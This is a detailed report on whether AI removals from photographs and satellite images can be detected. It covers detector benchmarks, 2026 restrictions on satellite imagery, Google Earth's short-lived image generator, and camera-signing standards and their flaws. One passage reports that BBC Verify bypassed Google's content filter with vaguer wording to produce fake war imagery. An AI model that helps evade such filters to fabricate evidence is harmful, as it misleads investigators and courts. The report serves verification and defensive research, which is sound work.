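One study measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered picture a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector, built on a vision model called DINOv3, scored 0.86 on one collection of edits, 0.69 on another and 0.52 on the newest. All the detectors were near chance when the edited patch covered less than 5% of the picture. They improved a lot above 20%, but DINOv3 needed a patch of about 65% to do as well as it did on synthetic images.

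These detectors would be nearly useless for removals that cover 2% of a photograph, the area a man at the far side of a yard might fill.

The scores also varied by editing model, from 0.90 for the easiest to detect to about 0.4 for Adobe Firefly and the FLUX.1 models. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate the edits as more authentic than real photographs. Pandolfini and colleagues attribute this partly to the newer models' realism. But the patches from the four easiest models covered 56% of the picture on average, and those from Firefly and FLUX.1 covered 5.5%, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the fill's quality from the effect of its size.

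The study's summary lists regenerated pictures among those that the detectors can reliably catch, which conflicts with its own finding that DINOv3 scored 0.60 on regenerated pictures overall and 0.71 on masked edits. The claim holds for older models, where DINOv3 scored 0.96 and 0.92 on pictures that two Stable Diffusion models had regenerated. The FLUX.1 pictures, which had small patches, lowered the average.

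Nebioglu and colleagues got a very different result for FLUX.1, with Hive reaching 87.4% accuracy on regenerated pictures. One likely reason is that Pandolfini and colleagues shrank every picture to a standard size before analysing it, which discards much of the fine detail where the decoder leaves its trace. *DINO-FIL* (2026), which tests a localization tool on AI fills, reports substantially better results at high resolution. Pandolfini and colleagues' FLUX.1 collection also mixed spliced pictures with regenerated ones. An archive that screens thumbnails or previews could lose the same fine detail, so it should give a detector the largest copy it has.

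### Satellite images

Research on detecting manipulated satellite images is newer. *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI era* (Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues, November 2024) reported that no public dataset of satellite images manipulated with generative AI existed. It also reported that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had acknowledged malicious manipulation of this kind, though it was not yet widespread.

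The team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built its set of 60 images because it found the available collections unsuitable for testing localization. The largest, RSFAKE-1M, has 500,000 real and 500,000 fake images, but Arndt and colleagues point out that its inpainted examples come without masks, so nobody can check whether a tool found the edited pixels. Another dataset, FLDCF, includes masks, but its fills try to recreate what was already there, whereas a removal succeeds only if the fill differs from the original. Two older collections use outdated generators, and many of the fakes across these datasets are too easy to spot because they have blurred textures, warped features or website logos.

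Thirty altered images can show that a tool works badly, but they are far too few to measure how well a good one works. Oak Ridge therefore followed up in November 2026 with a collection of 18,410 images. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) used it to test five detectors on wholly synthetic images and two localization tools on local edits.

The results support the criticism of RSFAKE-1M. Detectors trained on RSFAKE-1M scored between 88% and 98% on its own test images, but between 47% and 72% on images from the new collection. Detectors trained on the new collection generalized better to other datasets, although it has only about 2% as many images.

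The detectors wrongly flagged many genuine images from a source that was not in their training data. Of 333 such images, the best detector flagged 40 as fake (12%) and the worst flagged 272 (82%). The hardest genuine images included cloudy scenes, pictures with low contrast, and landscapes without buildings or trees. The ministry's empty field fits that last description, so a detector might well flag it even if nobody had altered it. The detectors caught only between 30% and 58% of images from RSPaint, a model designed to fill in parts of satellite pictures.

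For localization, TruFor reached an F1 of 0.80 after training on Oak Ridge's new collection, but that version scored only 0.41 on FLDCF's images. A version trained on FLDCF scored 0.95 on FLDCF's own images and 0.27 on Oak Ridge's. Copied objects and regenerated images remained the hardest to locate. Yandex's copied forest near Kronstadt is broadly a copied-object edit, though it was crude enough for people to notice. Because TruFor did much worse on unfamiliar images, and Arndt and colleagues used only one inpainting model, 0.80 is probably an optimistic figure for an image that arrives from a ministry.

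### Whether any benchmark tests removal

None of the satellite datasets described here has a category for removals. Oak Ridge's larger collection covers six kinds of manipulation, including pasted objects and generated patches, but none is the deliberate erasure of a building, vehicle or grave. Some of its edits may happen to cover something up, since the researchers pasted in forest and farmland, among other things, but they did not report those cases separately.

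Collections of ordinary photographs cover removals somewhat better. Pandolfini and colleagues say an older one, DEFACTO, contains various object removals, mostly made with techniques that predate generative AI. Mareen and colleagues mention GIM, which has more than a million altered images, including some from which a diffusion model removed objects. But the detector scores above either combine removals with other edits or come from tests that replaced objects. In Mareen and colleagues' own test, the closest edits to removals are random rectangles that the models filled without a text prompt. On the spliced versions of these, CAT-Net scored 0.92 and TruFor 0.72. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) has 231,000 edits from four programs that follow typed instructions, but those edits are additions, replacements and changed attributes.

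Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, study removal more directly, using figures from academic papers. In one task, they highlight the altered area, supply the original caption, and ask whether the editor inserted, removed or altered something. The best AI model answered correctly 60% of the time, and people 68%. An investigator with the yard photograph would have a harder job because nobody would have marked the altered area or written an honest caption. Finding the altered area was difficult in this test too. The best specialist tool's map overlapped the true area by 30%, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area.

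No published test appears to measure how well detectors find AI removals in conflict footage. Researchers could make one fairly easily by removing people, weapons and vehicles from footage that an archive already holds. For half of the results, they would splice only the edited area into the original frames, and for the rest they would regenerate the whole frames. They would then run all of the results through the conversions that platforms apply.

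### What a detector's result is worth

Even a detector that seldom flags genuine pictures can produce mostly false alarms if removals are rare. Nebioglu and colleagues found that Hive caught 10.2% of the spliced pictures, and that 94.4% of the pictures it flagged were altered. In a test with 1,000 spliced and 1,000 genuine pictures, that would mean 102 correct flags and about 6 false ones, so Hive would flag about 0.6% of the genuine pictures.

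Suppose an archive of 10,000 files contains 50 with a removal. The table shows the expected results if all 50 are spliced and if all 50 are fully regenerated. Hive caught 83.4% of fully regenerated files.

| | Spliced | Fully regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| Altered files flagged, out of 50 | 5 | 42 |
| Genuine files flagged, out of 9,950 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 41% |

With spliced removals, the archive's staff would have to examine 65 files to find five removals, and would miss the other 45. That might be worth doing, since 65 files is a manageable number. Treating the other 9,935 files as cleared would be a bad mistake, because 0.45% of them would contain a removal, hardly less than the 0.5% in the whole archive.

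The same flag means much more if investigators already have a reason to doubt a particular file. The general rule is:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of altered files flagged / share of genuine files flagged)

For spliced pictures the fraction is 10.2 / 0.6, or 17. Suppose a survivor's testimony has persuaded an investigator that there is a 50% chance somebody erased the officer. If Hive flagged the photograph, that chance would rise to about 94%. If it did not, the chance would fall only to about 47%. A prosecutor could reasonably use a flag to support the survivor, but a clean result should barely help the defence.

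The figure of 17 is less certain than it looks. The researchers ran only 1,000 images through each commercial service, so the false-alarm rate rests on a handful of pictures from research collections. War footage has often passed through several phones and platforms. If Hive wrongly flagged 2% of such pictures instead of 0.6%, the figure would fall to about 5, and a flag would raise the probability of an edit from 50% to 84%.

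A whole-picture detector also cannot show a court what somebody changed. It might flag the photograph because an editor removed the officer, or because a newspaper sharpened the picture with AI. A localization map is more useful because it shows investigators where to look. If it outlines a man-sized patch beside the wall, they can search other footage for that spot, ask the survivor where the officer stood, and test whether the phone's noise pattern is missing there. If it outlines the sky, the officer's removal is a less likely explanation for the flag.

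An expert who presents a detector's result should be able to give its false-alarm rate and its rate of missed removals for images like the exhibit, at the same size and after the same kind of conversion. An archive could measure both rates by running the detector on copies of its own files with removals added, and on a sample of files it knows to be genuine. It would need several hundred genuine files to estimate a false-alarm rate as low as 0.6% with any confidence, and finding them may be harder than making the edited copies.

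## Whether independent satellite images will be there to compare

If neither an examiner nor a detector can tell whether the ministry's image of an empty field is genuine, the investigator needs a second image of the same ground. Another satellite must have photographed the field at the right time, and whoever holds that image must be willing to release it. In 2026, the companies that sell most high-resolution satellite images stopped releasing many of their images of the Middle East, and investigators learned how well they could work without them.

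### Who holds the original scenes

Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, has more than 200 satellites and photographs most of the Earth's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. In most of its daily pictures, each pixel covers ground about 3 metres wide. Vantor, formerly Maxar, sells much sharper pictures, with pixels as small as 0.3 metres, but has far fewer satellites and mostly points them where customers ask. Airbus in France works similarly. The European Union's Copernicus programme provides free pictures from its Sentinel satellites, with pixels of 10 metres at best.

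Planet therefore probably has a picture of the ministry's field from most clear days, even if nobody was interested in the field at the time. Vantor may have none from the week in question, and nobody can order one afterwards.

A paying customer receives the satellite operator's image file, while the public mostly sees a cropped picture in a news report or a map service's composite of images from several operators and dates.

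An operator can vouch for a scene from its own records of which satellite took it, when, and how it was processed. But since no commercial operator appears to digitally sign images on board, a court has to take the company's word that nobody changed the master copy. Copernicus scenes are easier to check because people around the world download them soon after release, and a central copy altered later would no longer match theirs. Far fewer people hold any one commercial scene, and licences usually restrict sharing.

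American operators also need a government licence, which lets the government order them to withhold pictures for national security reasons. This power is known as shutter control, and CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

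Withholding an image harms an investigation less than altering it, because the investigator at least knows that something is missing. But companies have sometimes done more than withhold images. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key providers of satellite images have begun to restrict imagery of Gaza* summarises a November 2023 Semafor report that companies including Planet had restricted or obscured their images.

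### The Middle East restrictions of 2026

Satellite pictures embarrassed the US government early in its war with Iran. On 2 March, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike, CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. Over the next few days, journalists used other satellite pictures to show that the United States had probably hit the school in Minab.

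Planet began withholding images on 6 March. It made about 250,000 of them available again in early July, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). The best account of the situation in late November is *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi.

| Date in 2026 | What Planet did | Area |
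|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new pictures by 4 days | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
| 11 March | Lengthened the delay to 14 days | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld pictures indefinitely, backdated to about 9 March | Iran and the wider conflict region |
| Early July | Restored about 250,000 pictures | Includes nearly 800 sites in Iran |
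| By late November | Had restored part of the access | Middle East |

Planet said at first that it wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that in March Planet and Vantor both told the Washington Post they were not acting on government orders. But in April Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images voluntarily. Vantor said that nobody in the government had contacted it, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. The last two statements are hard to reconcile, though the US government is the companies' largest customer and may not need to make a formal request.

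Vantor says it is following its own long-standing policy. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* describes Vantor's limits on who can order new pictures or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces are operating or adversaries are attacking. The limit on old pictures directly obstructs comparison, because an investigator needs both a "before" and an "after" image. The limit on new orders could do more lasting damage, because Vantor may never take a picture that no customer is allowed to order.

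The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. They may become easier to impose, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

### Security and verification

The security argument is reasonable for fresh pictures, since a picture of parked aircraft could help Iran aim a missile at them the same day. But in May CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American companies' pictures, and Iran had satellite images of its own. Militarnyi reports that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering. If so, the restrictions may have hindered journalists more than Iran.

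Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted that some delay made sense but doubted that an indefinite hold did. He told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". This is convincing for aircraft and ships, which move, but less so for a damaged radar station, because Iran could still use a two-week-old picture to judge whether it needed to fire again.

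Investigators complain most about lost time. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said the blackout removes independent verification in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when the facts are still in dispute. A false image can spread widely in those hours. The New York Times found more than 110 AI fakes about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder. However, many were dramatic battle scenes that satellite pictures would not have prevented.

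A delay matters much less for a trial several years later, provided the operator keeps taking pictures and stores them, as Planet did. The BBC examined some of the restored pictures in July. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026) reports that the BBC found destroyed buildings around the port of Bushehr and craters in many runways, some of which Iran had already repaired. Planet's archive had therefore preserved evidence of damage that repairs were removing from the ground.

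Under its April policy, Planet promised to release pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. This was still a problem for anyone looking for removals, because an investigator would usually have to suspect a particular field before asking for a picture of it.

### A trench at three resolutions

Reporters at the Washington Post checked a large set of Iranian satellite images without new American ones. Iran had released images of more than a hundred strikes on sites that the United States and its partners controlled. The reporters compared these with the most recent high-resolution Planet images they could get, and with lower-resolution ones from Copernicus, and concluded that Iran's images were probably genuine. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, including ten that they found in older Planet images and that did not appear in Iran's.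 Evan Hill, one of the reporters, told CJR that newer Planet images would have let them be more precise and fully confident.

Iran wanted to display damage, so the main risk was that it had invented some. A low-resolution satellite image can often expose an invented ruin the size of a hangar, but it is much less likely to reveal the removal of something small.

Take a burial trench 30 metres long and 3 metres wide, which somebody has erased from a sharp image.

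| Pixel width | Typical source | Size of the trench in pixels | Area in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres | Vantor's sharpest pictures | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 metres | Planet's daily pictures | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| 10 metres | Free Sentinel-2 pictures | 3 × 0.3 | 0.9 |

At 0.3 metres, an analyst can see the trench's edges and probably the heaps of earth beside it. At 3 metres it is a line of ten pixels, which could just as well be a drainage ditch. Daily pictures may still show when the line appeared and when somebody filled it in.

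At 10 metres the trench fills at most 30% of each of three pixels, and the satellite records the average of everything inside a pixel. If fresh soil reflects 30% of the light and the surrounding field 20%, each of the three pixels comes out at:

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20% = 23%

That is only 3 points brighter than the rest of the field. If the trench lies evenly across two rows of pixels, the difference is 1.5 points. Rain, ploughing or a patch of dry ground could easily change the brightness by as much. So a free picture that shows an ordinary field neither confirms nor refutes the ministry's image, and a court should be wary if the ministry's lawyer offers one as corroboration.

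Free satellite images work better for detecting large removals. At 10-metre resolution, a burned area 200 metres square in a village covers 400 pixels, so an analyst would have a good chance of noticing that it was missing from somebody else's image.

### Radar and the free European archive

Bellingcat released a free damage map of Iran and the Gulf on 7 April, three days after Planet's indefinite hold, according to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through*. The map uses radar data from Sentinel-1 and applies a t-test, a standard statistical test, to each pixel. The test compares the change in the average echo with how much the echo normally varies:

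t = (average after − average before) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ measure how much the echo varied before and after the date of interest, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of radar images. For example, a building's echo might average 10 units in 16 images before a strike and 7 units in 4 images after it, varying by about 1 unit in each period. Then t is about −5.4, and chance alone would very rarely produce a drop that large.

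Such a map could help if a government edited the rubble out of a picture to make a bombed district look intact. It suits lasting changes over a wide area. The test needs several images from after the event, so a truck that stood in a field for one day would barely change the averages. The trench is too narrow for Sentinel-1 to distinguish from the ground around it.

Free satellite data are often best for finding where something happened, and commercial images for identifying what it was. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, describes a 2023 tool that combined the two to track destruction in Gaza. Without the sharper commercial images, its users have trouble identifying the type of building destroyed in a strike and the weapon used.

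The EU also restricts Copernicus images. Williams found that since 28 March 2026 it had released Sentinel images of Gaza and parts of Israel and the West Bank 24 hours late, without announcing the delay. On 15 July, after a request from the US government, the EU began a similar delay for the Gulf of Oman. It published that decision and withdrew it two weeks later, but kept the delay. In AFP's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), an EU spokesperson acknowledged "restrictive measures" but would not confirm where they applied.

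Geoawesome argues that a one-day delay makes the images less useful for following fast-moving events, but that they keep their value for later documentation. That seems right. An evidence archive can protect itself further at little cost by downloading every Sentinel scene of a conflict zone on release and timestamping the hashes.

### Google Earth's image generator

Google Earth is free, and in many places it has much sharper pictures than Copernicus. It also keeps older pictures, sorted by date. It may have nothing from the week an investigator needs, but investigators have used it to expose important fakes. BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* describes how Bellingcat used these older pictures to show that satellite images the Russian defence ministry released about flight MH17 in 2014 were false.

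On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to the web version. A user zoomed in on a place, clicked "Create Image" and typed a request. Google's model, Nano Banana 2, took the real picture of that spot and returned a new one with the same light, angle and colours. The feature was free and available worldwide from its first day. Suggested uses included property plans and images of Pompeii before the eruption.

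Within hours, researchers had produced more alarming fake images. Henk van Ess, a Dutch open-source researcher, made one of a nuclear plant in Iran and another of a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, showed Russian tanks in Kyiv, and NPR showed Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal on fire. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists added a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google said it blocked harmful topics, but BBC Verify got past the block with vaguer wording. These edits added or damaged things. A request for an empty field would presumably have been even less likely to trigger a filter, because it doesn't sound harmful.

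Google's main defence was SynthID, its invisible watermark. It slightly changes a picture's pixels in a way that people don't notice but Google's detector can recognise. Google said that anyone unsure about a picture could check it with the Gemini app or with Lens, its image search tool. But a Google checking tool found no watermark in van Ess's fakes, and Gemini labelled some of BBC Verify's fakes as real. It is unclear whether the watermark was damaged or the tools failed to read it.

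Even a reliable checker would mostly help when it finds SynthID, which means a Google AI tool very probably made or altered the picture, as with the enhanced frame of Alex Pretti. If it finds nothing, someone may have used another company's editor, or a screenshot, crop or compression might have weakened the mark. In *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen*, anlen and Gregory (2026) point out that pictures go through all three within minutes of leaving Google. They also object that watermarking leaves journalists and investigators to sort true from false.

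Google withdrew the generator on 31 July, conceding that people trust Google Earth as a reliable view of the world. It called the withdrawal temporary, "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails", but does not appear to have brought the generator back.

The generator did not alter the shared map. Google said that generated pictures never appeared there, and none of the researchers seems to have found otherwise. Someone looking up the hospital in Gaza on Google Earth would have seen no new crater, whereas the false forest near Kronstadt is part of the map that all Yandex users see. The claim by anlen and Gregory that Google "briefly changed one of the world's most trusted sources of evidence" is right about the product and perhaps its reputation, but the archive used to expose the MH17 images did not change.

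Fact-checkers often publish a Google Earth screenshot beside a frame of video to prove where somebody filmed it. Such screenshots are now weaker evidence, because a reader can no longer assume that they show the real map. If the fact-checker gives the coordinates and the date of the image, the reader can open the same view and check. If the screenshot is going to court, the lawyer should also try to get the original scene from the satellite operator, which in 2026 has sometimes taken months.

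## Whether signing at capture can keep ahead of editing tools

Better editing software does not defeat a sound signature, because even a perfect edit changes the photograph's hash. According to Apple (2026), the iPhone 18 Pro has both an upgraded Clean Up, a tool that erases unwanted objects, and the Reference Image mode. Gregory explains that if the user erases something from a photograph taken in that mode, it remains in the signed reference image.

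Signing can also fail when the camera doesn't sign, a platform strips the record, someone points the camera at a screen, or an attacker gets a trusted signature onto a false picture. Whether signing keeps ahead of removal edits depends on how often these failures happen.

### Footage that nobody signed

No one appears to have published the share of the world's photographs and videos, or of conflict footage, that carries a camera's signature. The share is probably very small. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photograph by default, but most other devices that can sign need a special mode, a paid licence or both. The cheapest phone with Apple's signing mode costs $1,199. At launch the mode was unavailable in China, and users in the European Union could view the mode's reference images but not take them.

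An opt-in mode suits a photojournalist who plans ahead, but a witness who sees soldiers enter a yard has only a few seconds. Gregory describes Apple's mode as rebooting the camera into a strict state before it takes the picture. The user must also choose to have Apple develop the signed negative. The phone then moves the negative to the deleted photos and purges it after 30 days unless the user restores it. An investigator who reaches the witness before then should probably ask for the negative as well as the developed picture, because the negative holds the sensor's own signature, while the developed picture carries the signature Apple puts on every reference image.

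Signing also comes too late for footage that already exists. If Mnemonic signed all 15 million items in its archives tomorrow, the signatures would prove only what the files contained when they were signed, not whether they had been edited before then.

### Records lost in sharing

A signed file can lose its record soon after it leaves the phone. Awan and Collomosse (2026) write in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that many social media platforms strip C2PA metadata. Even organisations that want to keep the record can lose it. In a presentation on the Canadian broadcaster CBC's plans for Content Credentials, Armstrong (2025) notes that the networks that deliver pictures to readers often strip the credentials, especially when resizing. He also found that checking tools did not consistently show a file's full history.

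Platforms are not very good at reading each other's records either. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram recognised some pictures from Meta's image generator as AI-made but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. This is only indirect evidence about camera signatures, since the study concerned AI labels and Meta's label uses a different format from C2PA's. In a sign of improvement, C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee, although membership does not guarantee that an uploaded video keeps its manifest.

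A watermark that leads to a stored copy of the manifest can make up for some of this loss. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) judge that a securely made manifest linked to a watermark is good enough for high-confidence results. They judge that fingerprints are not, and would leave them to experts examining a file by hand. But attackers can remove or forge watermarks, and a forged one could lead a verifier to the manifest of a different picture. A witness may also not want a company to hold the manifest.

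For a court, the most dependable remedy is to get the file from the phone that recorded it, because a platform strips the signature only from its own copy.

### Laws in California and Europe

A California law, AB 853, addresses both unsigned footage and the removal of provenance records. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and let users see it. They also must not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 853*.

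A year later, the law begins to apply to manufacturers. Devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must by default embed a hidden disclosure in what they record. For this disclosure, the California Legislature's *California Statutes* (2025) lists the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The provision does not mention a signature, the photographer's name or a location, though a manufacturer that followed C2PA's standard would sign the record. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the requirement covers voice recorders as well as cameras and phones. TechNet (2025), an industry group that led a coalition against parts of the bill, called the requirement commercially impractical and predicted higher costs with little demonstrated benefit.

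If manufacturers build the feature into every phone they sell, it will eventually reach war zones, but slowly. Suppose every new phone signed its videos from 2028, and people in a town replaced a fifth of their phones each year, chosen at random. After n years, the share of phones that sign would be:

1 − 0.8ⁿ

That is 20% after one year, 49% after three and 89% after ten. A town where people mostly buy second-hand phones would take longer.

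Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the output in a machine-readable way, but does not require cameras to sign anything. Such a mark might expose someone who used a mainstream editor to remove an officer from an image without thinking about the mark. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no mark.

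### Photographs of a screen

If someone photographs an edited picture on a screen, the camera still produces a valid signature, so a defence against this trick has to recognise the screen. Sony checks the subject for depth. Apple runs an AI model over the raw sensor data to look for fraud, but keeps the model's workings private. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether the model looks for photographs of screens.

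Software can also check the picture itself for traces that a screen tends to leave. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a detector that uses wavy interference patterns, softened edges and uneven lighting. It was right on 98.89% of its test pictures but was less reliable on high-quality photographs of modern OLED displays, which a careful forger would presumably choose.

Timestamps give some protection even when no one can tell that a photograph was taken of a screen. A forger has to edit the picture before photographing it again, so the new photograph has a later timestamp than the event. If other evidence puts the killing at 10:15 and the signed photograph could not have been taken before 18:00, the court knows it is not a direct record of the killing. This works only with a system like Apple's that proves the earliest time a photograph could have been taken. A standard C2PA timestamp could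 not distinguish the forgery from a genuine photograph signed offline and timestamped that evening.

The speed of editing matters for signing at capture. If live-video editors such as StreamErase ran on a laptop instead of a data-centre chip, a forger could photograph an edited scene almost as it happened, and the timestamps would look right.

### Nikon's signing fault

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. It confirmed a fault on 4 September, according to an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera could put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. In a later demonstration, the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. Anyone who knew the method could presumably have obtained a Nikon signature for a photograph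 edited to remove an officer.

Nikon suspended the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. The suspension stopped more cameras from getting certificates, but PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras already holding one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. A forger could therefore keep signing by not connecting. The revocation also covered honest owners, so genuine photographs signed with those certificates lost their trusted status too. Nikon had not restored the service by 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

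Revoking a certificate helps only if verifiers check for revocation. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested one of Horshack's pictures months after Nikon had revoked the camera's certificate. Adobe's checking tool reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. C2PA had certified both tools. Its standard makes the revocation check optional, out of concern for privacy, and forbids the use of published lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that such lists would protect privacy better than the one method C2PA allows, asking the issuer about the certificate.

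They found other faults:

- They changed the GPS position in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, which leaves that data outside the part of the file that the signature protects. A checking tool displayed the false position.
- They replaced a photograph's timestamp without breaking the signature, because nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp.
- A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

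None of these three failures would let someone hide a removal, because the signature still covers the pixels. They could still weaken evidence in a trial about where and when something happened. An honest timestamp service certifies only the present time, so a swapped timestamp should make a photograph look newer than it is, not older. The Arizona failure is a particular problem for slow-moving atrocity cases. An archive can reduce the risk by checking signed files when they arrive, keeping the results, and adding a timestamp while the certificate is still valid.

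Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. That is good advice for anyone who would rely on a website's verification tick, but a court can also ask the manufacturer whether it has revoked the certificate and whether that device model has a known fault. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of its standard, in January 2026, but addressed none of their remaining concerns in version 2.4 that April.

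Microsoft helped found C2PA, yet Young and colleagues write in a Microsoft study that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, because the signing has to happen in a protected part of the hardware. On most devices other than phones, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. That may be tolerable in a film studio, but in an atrocity case the camera's owner may have something to hide.

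Apple's design partly solves this by putting the key in the sensor. Apple can also revoke a single photograph, or everything from one sensor, so one compromised phone need not discredit all the others the way the Nikon fault did.

### Blurring a witness's face

Human rights groups often have to alter genuine footage before they publish it, most obviously to hide a witness's identity. Blurring the witness's face changes the file's hash, just as removing an officer from the footage would.

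When someone blurs a witness's face, an editing program that supports C2PA can record the blur. But the camera's manifest stays in the file and may contain a thumbnail that shows her face. The standard allows the editor to remove the thumbnail, but verifiers then have no picture of the scene before the edit. If the editor also erased an officer, verifiers would have to rely on the editing program's description of what it did.

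A zero-knowledge proof could replace that trust. It is a short piece of data that convinces a verifier that a statement is true while keeping the underlying facts secret. For a blurred photograph y, the statement would be:

there is a picture x, signed by a trusted camera, and blurring box B in x gives exactly y

The verifier sees the edited picture y and the box B that was blurred, but never the signed original x. If someone had also erased the officer, they could not make a valid proof, because blurring the box in the signed picture would leave him in the yard. Blurring the officer instead would leave a visible blur that the other side could ask about. Cropping calls for more caution, because a valid proof that a photograph was only cropped does not rule out that the officer stood in the part that was cut off.

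Proofs of edits have been slow and expensive to make. In *ZK-IMG* (2022), the fastest proof for a high-definition picture took 7.5 seconds on a rented machine with 64 processor cores and 512 gigabytes of memory. That time leaves out the hashing that ties the proof to a particular picture, which needed far more computing. With hashing included, the cheapest proof cost $0.48 per picture. At that price, proving each frame of a 90-second video at 30 frames per second would cost about $1,300. The figures are four years old, but *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) still calls such proofs inefficient. It proposes a faster kind of signature that stays valid after cropping but not after blurring.

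Hiding a location takes much less computation, because the proof deals with two coordinates instead of millions of pixels. Awan and Collomosse built a proof that a photograph was taken within a chosen distance of a public point. A laptop made the 768-byte proof in 0.64 seconds and checked it in 0.22 seconds. Over distances of around 50 kilometres, the approximation was off by at most 36 metres in 99% of tests. Someone who photographed blood on a pavement in Shiraz could prove they were within 50 kilometres of the city centre without telling the police which street they were on.

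C2PA has no standard format for these proofs, so ordinary checking tools would not be able to read them. The camera also has to sign the position, and a phone does not do this if it leaves its GPS data outside the protected part of the file.

### What a missing signature means

Suppose, for now, that no altered file carries a valid camera signature. Let s be the share of genuine files that cameras signed, and k the share of those records that survive until an investigator receives the file. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a file is altered by:

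1 / (1 − s × k)

| Genuine files signed (s) | Records that survive (k) | Odds of alteration multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1.05 |
| 90% | 100% | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 |

Probably less than 5% of conflict footage reaches investigators with a signature today, so they can infer almost nothing from a missing one. They could infer very little more if nearly every phone signed its footage but platforms stripped nine in ten signatures.

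A missing signature can raise the odds that a file was altered by a factor of 10, but the resulting probability depends on how common removals are. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 files, 50 of which have had something removed. If 90% of the genuine files arrive with valid signatures and none of the altered ones do, 995 genuine files and 50 altered ones are unsigned. An unsigned file is then still about 95% likely to be genuine. A judge should not treat a file as suspect just because it is unsigned, and doing so would also penalise witnesses with old phones. The archive would still gain a lot, because its staff could look for all 50 removals among 1,045 files instead of 10,000.

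The Nikon fault shows that altered files can carry valid signatures. If a share f of them do, finding a signature multiplies the odds that a file is genuine by:

s × k / f

Suppose 1% of altered files carry a valid signature. A signature then multiplies the odds that a file is genuine by 90 if 90% of genuine files arrive signed, but by only 5 if 5% do. A few forged signatures therefore do the most harm while genuine ones are rare, as they are now. An investigator can improve on these averages by checking which camera model signed the file, since a signature from a model with a known fault deserves much less weight than one from a model that researchers have attacked without success.

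### Measurements that would help

Archives could record whether each new file arrives with a valid camera signature and report the share that do. They should break the results down by country and type of source, because a figure for photojournalists in Kyiv would be useless for judging a villager's video from Darfur. To learn whether missing signatures were never added or were lost on the way, archives could ask a sample of contributors for the file on their phone and compare it with the copy that came through a platform.

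Platforms are easier to test. Researchers could upload the same signed photographs and videos to each one every few months, download them, and count how many records survive. The first round should happen before California's duty begins on 1 January 2027, to provide a baseline for later results.

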